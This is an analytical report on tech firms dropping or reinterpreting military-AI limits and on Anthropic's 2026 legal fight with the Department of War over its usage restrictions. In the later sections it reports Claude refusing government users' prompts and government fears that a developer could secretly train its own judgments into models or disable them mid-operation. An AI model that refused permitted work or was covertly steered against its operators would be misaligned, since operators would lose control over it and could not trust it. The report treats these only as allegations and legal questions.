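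Google and OpenAI repealed their rules by deleting the words. A company can also reinterpret a rule, keeping the words but deciding that they allow something they had seemed to forbid. Outsiders can spot a repeal by comparing two versions of a web page, but they usually learn of a reinterpretation only when somebody reports a contract.

| Rule | When it applied | What stood behind it | What became of it |
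|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: no military or intelligence use of its technology | From 2014 | A term in the sale of the company to Google | Google never announced a repeal, but now supplies the military |
| Google: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | June 2018 to February 2025 | A web page, and staff who had protested | Repealed |
| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" use | Until January 2024 | A web page | Repealed |
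| OpenAI: no use to develop or use weapons | Still in the policy | A web page, and the power to close accounts | Reinterpreted, then opened to exceptions |
| Axon: no face recognition on body cameras | From June 2019 | An ethics board without a veto | Trial began in December 2025 |

### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Google joined that September without announcing it, and the news site Gizmodo revealed its role in March 2018. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. It told staff the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that managers hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

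About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Gizmodo reported about a dozen resignations, while Kelleher (2018) wrote of dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

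Google listed four kinds of AI it would not pursue. They included technologies whose main purpose "is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The petitioners had wanted more. A program that labels objects in a video does not have injury as its main purpose, so Google could arguably have done the Maven work under its new principles. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas including cybersecurity, recruitment and veterans' healthcare.

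The pledge had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It added that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have given up much. The Pentagon replaced Google on Maven with Palantir, an American data analysis company, and by 2025 had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion. Google returned to large defence contracts well before it changed its principles, winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022.

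### Google deletes the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 AI principles. Under the old principles, it refused to work on weapons and abusive surveillance, and it weighed benefits against risks for other technology that might cause harm. In the new *AI Principles*, Google dropped the refusals and kept the weighing, promising to proceed "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Almost any single project can pass a test like that, and Google, which does the weighing, also earns revenue from the projects it approves.

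Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its AI unit Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They described a global competition for AI leadership, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Rivalry with China was already a common argument for military AI in 2018, so it can't fully explain why Google changed its mind in 2025. Google's competitors' behaviour had changed more. OpenAI had dropped its own ban a year earlier, though Microsoft and Amazon had sold to the Pentagon throughout.

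The post did not mention that Google had dropped the pledge. Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google complaining that the company had only repeated a "vague" commitment to pursue AI responsibly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The news agency AFP noted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Five months after the change, Google was one of four companies to sign a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for AI prototypes. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the prototypes were meant for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The timing fits a commercial or political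 motive but doesn't prove one.

Hassabis said in an interview after the change that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, quoted the remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and replied that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Perhaps Hassabis meant that the company's values were the same and only the wording was new. If so, he was describing a repeal as a reinterpretation, and Turner was right that the two versions contain different promises.

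### DeepMind's older promise and the 2026 contract

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology, according to a remark by Hassabis that Turner quotes. That made the promise a contract term, which was supposed to protect it better than a policy on a web page. But after the sale, the founders who had negotiated the agreement worked for Google, and the employees who cared about the promise were not parties to the agreement. Hassabis told his biographer that he had at first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust, and had then decided to put his energy into building trust and having a say in decisions.

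In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind staff, around 5 per cent of the unit, signed a letter asking it to end military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Department of War use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", the wording the department had been demanding from AI companies since January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the agreement describes the technology as "not intended for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human control. Legal experts quoted in the article said this creates no enforceable duty. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI said Google must also adjust its safety settings if they block a lawful use.

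Google could keep its 2018 promise without anyone's cooperation because the promise was about its own conduct. In 2026 it instead said how it hoped its customer would behave, and Turner says it also affirmed that it could not veto any use.

Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had also signed a personal pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the contract appears to violate the pledge, and wanted Dean to threaten to leave. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal offered a possible defence of the signers, telling Fortune that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, so Google is not yet supplying the software to control such a weapon. The researcher also worried about the precedent for later models, which might be able to run on one.

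### Why the staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal before Google concluded it. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that they worked on AI and warned that such systems "do make mistakes". The number of signers later reached about 1,000, or about one in two hundred of the roughly 190,000 people Google's parent company now employs. About one in twenty signed the Maven petition, based on the company's roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018.

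Turner and a Google director resigned in June 2026 (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons why staff had lost influence. Layoffs had made them less secure, and managers hoped AI could replace some of them. Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that the Maven protesters had used to organise. It had also become more willing to punish protest, and in April 2024 it dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. Many staff never heard about the 2026 deal from Google, and Turner learned of it from a group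 chat shortly before midnight.

Google also had more to lose by refusing than it had over Maven, and this probably mattered at least as much. Maven was a small contract, and ending it brought no retaliation. By April 2026 the government had punished Anthropic for refusing the same terms, and several competitors had accepted them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the department named eight companies, including Google, in its 1 May announcement of classified AI agreements. With so many other suppliers available, a refusal by Google would have harmed the department little and might have hurt Google a good deal.

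Some staff have since sought more formal power. Fortune (2026) reported that in May two unions asked Google to recognise them on behalf of DeepMind's British employees, about 1,000 people in London. Google said the process was at an early stage. A recognised union could bargain over working conditions but would not automatically get a vote on which customers Google serves.

### OpenAI's ban, and what replaced it

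Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI forbade any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI had said the rewrite was meant to make the policy "clearer" and "more readable", and its public changelog entry for that date still mentions only clarity and more specific guidance.

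When reporters asked why it had deleted its entire ban on military use, OpenAI said it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. Its spokesperson told Verdict that it was "not clear" whether the old wording allowed this. A project for a military agency is hard to reconcile with a ban on military use, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and exempted defensive cybersecurity, much as Google had listed permitted military work in 2018.

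Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, said the company had replaced a rule about safety with one about legality, and that much of warfare is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objected to treating weapons as separate from the command systems around them. OpenAI may never have applied the rule it gave up. In 2023 it declined to say whether it would enforce its ban on military use, and some American military personnel were apparently already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

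OpenAI kept its ban on weapons but reinterpreted it. In January 2024 its spokesperson said that nobody, including the military, could use its technology to develop or use weapons or to injure others. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons company, on systems that detect and stop attacking drones. OpenAI said this was consistent with its policies because the purpose was to protect people. But a system that shoots down drones is a weapon by most definitions, even if its purpose is defensive.

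The wording of the ban then became stricter while OpenAI's military business grew. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, forbade "weapons development, procurement, or use" a few months after the company had signed its own prototype contract with the Pentagon. A reader of that page would not have guessed that the contract existed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, is more explicit. Customers need OpenAI's "review and approval" to use the services for national security, and the company can grant chosen partners exceptions to its other bans. In effect, OpenAI has replaced its general prohibition of 2023 with a permit system.

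OpenAI set out the terms for such permits in July 2026. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment", or attempts to escape legal oversight. OpenAI wrote that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", and that human judgment does not require a person to approve each action. People may decide beforehand what type of target a system can attack, where and for how long.

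This is looser than OpenAI's published position five months earlier, when its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. Even then, the contract barred such use only where law or department policy required human control. That policy, a 2023 directive, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so by July OpenAI had adopted roughly the department's standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore overstates the limits when it says OpenAI has written bans on autonomous weapons into its Pentagon work.

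OpenAI has more means of enforcing its current limits than it had for its 2023 ban. It supplies the model only through the cloud, with safeguards that it says it controls, and it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. It has also hired people to apply the rules, including Zier, a former Pentagon official, and Sarah Yager, its human rights lead. Yager told Fortune that she had at first suspected her post was a publicity stunt but had since had some influence (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*). OpenAI compares its decisions to case law, but while courts publish theirs, it has promised only to share its precedents within the company.

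Outsiders can check little of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon because the company has released only excerpts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a request. The clause appeared in a document obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. OpenAI said that the clause came from a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI could settle whether the clause was in the signed contract by publishing the full agreement.

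### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells mostly to police forces, but it went further than Google or OpenAI in letting outsiders judge its products. In 2018 it set up an ethics board that included academics, former police chiefs and civil liberties specialists. The board could publish its advice but could not stop a product. In June 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not yet reliable enough and made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Axon agreed not to sell it but said it would continue its research.

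In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, despite the vote, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned within days, and Smith paused the project.

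The resignations achieved what the vote had not, probably because they made news. But members can resign only once, and those who had left no longer had a formal say when face recognition came back. By then Axon had created a new advisory council.

Face recognition came back in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. About 50 officers took part, and staff reviewed the matches afterwards instead of alerting officers on the street. Smith described the trial as early research and said the technology had improved. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the old board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or independent testing. Axon could say it had broken no promise, since the 2019 advice depended on the technology's reliability at the time. But the advice left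 open who would decide when the technology was good enough, and by 2025 Axon was deciding that itself.

### Companies that set no limits

Palantir never pledged to restrict military use of its products. When it listed its shares in 2020, its chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors that engineers may know how to build software but have no special knowledge of what justice requires. He also argued that a country that sends soldiers into danger owes them good tools, much as Dow's president had said about napalm in 1967. In 2019 more than 200 employees raised concerns about Palantir's work for the US immigration enforcement agency, but the company renewed the contract.

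Palantir told investors that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party and that it generally avoided customers whose conduct conflicted with its support for Western democracies. This rule resembles Heckler & Koch's list of green countries. It is easier to keep than a restriction on use because the company only has to know who its customers are, not what they do. Palantir also gives up little revenue by keeping it, as its largest customers are Western governments.

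Microsoft and Amazon did not follow Google in 2018. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that October that the company would sell the US military its best technology, and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. He argued that Microsoft would have more influence over the ethics of military AI if it took part. When workers protested a contract to supply the Army with headsets the next year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, warned that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

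OpenAI now gives much the same reason for leaving most decisions to the government. Its July 2026 principles say that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should settle how governments use AI. It still reserves the right to reject a project, a right Karp would also claim. But OpenAI has published the uses it would reject, so its staff and customers can hold it to them, at least until it revises them.

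## What happened when Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms?

In talks with the Department of War that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic was also willing to drop most of its limits on military use. It insisted on only two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, but the department would not accept them. Within a week in February and March 2026, President Trump barred Anthropic from all federal work, Hegseth told defence contractors to stop dealing with it, and the department excluded Claude under two different laws. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September. Both rulings stand for now.

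### The agreement and its two restrictions

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was for two years and up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Military customers had a looser usage policy than the public. By January 2026, that policy let them analyse foreign intelligence, collect some intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The two restrictions stayed in the policy throughout.

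Anthropic could enforce its restrictions only through the contract, because it had no control over a model after delivering it. The department did not seem to mind the restrictions at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, while they were in force, the department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

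Anthropic defended the restrictions mainly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled things existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started it.

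### "Any lawful use"

The talks concerned GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department said Anthropic could put Claude on it only by removing all its restrictions and letting the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". From December 2025, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

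A meeting on 4 December caused trouble later. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since it allowed exceptions. But to a military buyer, it meant an officer might have to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that told officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading that promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". It turned the department's position in its talks with one company into a rule for all suppliers, so Michael could hardly let Anthropic keep its two restrictions without an exception to Hegseth's order.

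At about the same time, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said the company had raised the matter with Palantir, and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The record before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or morality. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and before the department took any action, Amodei told it that he had no objection.

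The dispute was also becoming public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Both negotiators complained about the publicity in their emails.

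### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said he had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

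He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and made two contradictory threats in case it did not. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do, or could undermine democratic values, and that the company could not "in good conscience" allow them.

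At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, the president called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He wrote that if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time, he would use his full powers against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, although Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months.

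These orders went far beyond the dispute over weapons and surveillance. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin pointed out that they would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and barred a company that used a Claude chatbot for customer service from being a defence contractor. Agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models that Friday. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use, and a State Department official told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

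### Two designations on the same day

Hegseth made the formal findings on Tuesday 3 March, under two laws that let him exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the older one, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. Any federal agency can use the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has broader wording.

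| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the act might do to the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
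| What it covers | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | None required in advance, but Congress must receive an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Under either law, the secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

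The written case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum that Michael had finished the day before. He assessed the risk himself while still negotiating with the company, although under the department's regulations for section 3252 the under secretary for intelligence should have done so. Michael said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here". The next day the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence firms.

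Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges still described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military got AI during the war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So from April the department could keep Claude out of its own work, while the wider ban was on hold.

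### The rivals

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was right. OpenAI made its deal within hours of the ban, on terms that came close to "any lawful use". By 1 May the department had agreements on classified AI with eight companies, including Google.

In a memo to staff on 27 February, which The Information published the following week, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's terms "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the department were saying about them was "just straight up lies". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, favoured AI regulation and had kept its red lines. He had a commercial interest in that view, but some employees of his rivals OpenAI and Google shared part of it, since they filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

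The new agreements gave the department substitutes for Claude, which made losing it easier but weakened the case for declaring Anthropic a threat. A buyer with several willing suppliers has less need for such a declaration because it can simply stop ordering from the one it dislikes.

### The government's case

The department's main argument was about continuity of operations. Soldiers had come to rely on Claude, and Michael feared that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought a red line had been crossed. The telephone call that Anthropic had described on 4 December would also have put the company in the chain of decision. A commander who doesn't know whether a tool will work when needed cannot rely on it in planning, even if the supplier has never interfered.

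The second part of the government's case was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael said the risk had risen in stages. By his account, Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the department more than the law did and asked for an approval role. It then used the talks "for Anthropic's own public relations" and became more hostile in the press. Finally, it questioned the use of Claude in an operation that Michael said its existing contract clearly allowed. Government lawyers argued that a department that could not trust a supplier was entitled to predict trouble, and that judges should defer to such predictions about national security.

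The department soon stopped arguing that Anthropic could access deployed models. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it could not access a deployed model. A week later Michael discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

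The government's point about new versions was harder to answer. A deployed model does not change, but the military will want better ones, and Anthropic trains each replacement. The government said Anthropic could "surreptitiously" build its moral and policy judgments into a model in advance, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code. This concern did not depend on the contract, so Lin concluded that, by the government's own reasoning, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing on 27 February. She counted this against the claim that the refusal had caused the designation. She also noted that the department tested each version with prompts modelled on real tasks and had offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage.

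The government added that ordinary purchasing rules were not enough, because other contractors might build Claude into what they sold to the military. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that the normal rules for excluding contractors already limited subcontracts.

Fifteen outside briefs in Washington supported Anthropic, some of them from former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. The only brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" could not end judicial review, but said a company that had become embedded in military systems could not expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made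 a similar point after the April order, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He wrote that the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief. He called the order a "stay" for the government, though the court had actually denied Anthropic a stay.

### The two rulings side by side

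Lin ruled on 27 August, without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The appeals court in Washington ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| Question | Lin, 27 August | Katsas and Rao, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which acts did the court review? | The two social media orders and the section 3252 designation | The exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Act |
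| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The law is about covert sabotage, and Anthropic was open about its terms | Yes. The law covers open restrictions and needs no bad motive |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No. It acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No. It should have had notice first | Yes. Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
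| Did the department consider milder measures? | Nothing showed that it had | A "clean break" was reasonable |
| Result | Orders and designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

Anthropic won only part of its case in California. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, because the company had cited purchasing laws only in passing. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

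The two courts interpreted the same incidents differently. Lin considered Claude's refusal of prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a minor fault that Anthropic had promptly fixed. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) said that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had "on more than one occasion" stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also treated the question about the overseas operation as a dispute over whether the contract allowed it, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform.

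The majority put more weight on training than Lin did. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, its name for a set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority accepted that Anthropic had no "kill switch", but observed that the company shapes each new version and that the department could not go on using systems "trapped in amber". This is the best version of the government's argument, but it applies to every developer of large AI models, since all of them decide in training what their models will refuse. The government also conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model.

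The two courts required different amounts of proof that no milder measures were available. Lin found only stock phrases saying so, and six identical letters to Congress that lacked the explanation section 3252 requires. Katsas found it enough that the secretary had chosen to avoid "the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. Amodei had already offered the department a milder measure, which was help with an orderly departure.

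### Was it the speech or the refusal?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says, but the government may decline a contract whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic's statement of 26 February both refused the clause and criticised the government's position, and the penalties came the next day. Timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked them.

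In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology" were a poor guide to whether the action was lawful, and noted that the same post demanded full access "for every lawful purpose".

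Lin answered that the same reasoning applied to the restrictions, which were just as old as the advocacy. The publicity, however, was new in February. The private emails stayed polite, but Michael's memorandum criticised the company because it had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Lin took the friendly email of 4 March as a sign that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

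The courts also placed the burden of proof differently. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the government's acts are considered separately. Anthropic's refusal of a clause explains why the department stopped using Claude, as Katsas held, but not why the arts endowment had to stop or why a contractor could not buy a chatbot from Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is strongest for those last two measures, and Hegseth's own lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for the contractor order. The exclusion under the 2018 Act is harder to judge because the department defended it with Michael's memorandum, which lists both the refusal and the bad press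 as reasons.

The judges also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days before hers in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that officials had labelled a Chinese military company. The judges in that case held that, without a particular reason for urgency, the government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer. For the 2018 Act, however, Katsas accepted the department's claim that it had to move quickly. He also held that any mistake had done no harm. The department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June. Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier chance would have helped. That assumes Hegseth would have been no easier to persuade before he announced that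 his decision was final.

### What does it mean to "manipulate" a product?

The case in Washington depended mostly on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 Act. Anthropic argued that the word required ill intent because Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority instead used dictionary definitions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes these as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" for "manipulate" and "to decline to grant or allow" for "deny". The majority reasoned that Anthropic controls how Claude operates and so denies the department some functions. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

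Henderson thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", must mean deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She did not think Congress had aimed the Act at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. Under the majority's reading, she added, a supplier willing to enforce such restrictions posed a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". Because she thought the Act did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the free speech question.

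Each reading has support in the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary", so it seems to have wanted a broader law. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, so a reader would expect it to mean similar acts. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

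The majority's definition could cover ordinary suppliers. A map company whose licence allows 500 users controls its product in a way that denies it to the 501st, and Boeing controls much about an aircraft that the Air Force might like to change. Neither is likely to be designated a supply chain risk, but the definition would not prevent it. They would have to rely on the requirement that the secretary find the exclusion necessary and milder measures unavailable, and the majority reviewed those findings with considerable deference.

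### Why both rulings can stand

Neither court reviewed the other's decision. Section 3252 cases go to ordinary trial courts, but Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over exclusions under the 2018 Act, so Lin could not have set aside the exclusion under that Act. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That section covers adversaries who subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers any person who manipulates a product, so a company can fall under the Act without falling under section 3252.

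As a result, Anthropic can again sell to civilian agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude for their own business. The department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Hegseth tried to impose a broader ban in February but failed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, but for contractors this is true only of their work for the department.

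The Washington ruling matters more for a supplier in a similar dispute, because a secretary who wants to exclude a company over its terms can use the 2018 Act instead of section 3252. Under that Act, dealing openly is no defence. The two courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile than their readings of the statutes, and Anthropic has used that conflict in its appeal.

### Removal, lost business and Mythos

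The department's deadline for removing Claude fell at the start of September 2026. Accounts differ on how far it had got by then. Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic needed no injunction because it had not yet lost its federal contracts. She answered that this was because of her March order, which had restored the status quo without requiring the department to use Claude.

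Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other business linked to the department by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the ban meant for them. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the FDA. Trade associations told the court that their members had cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared similar treatment.

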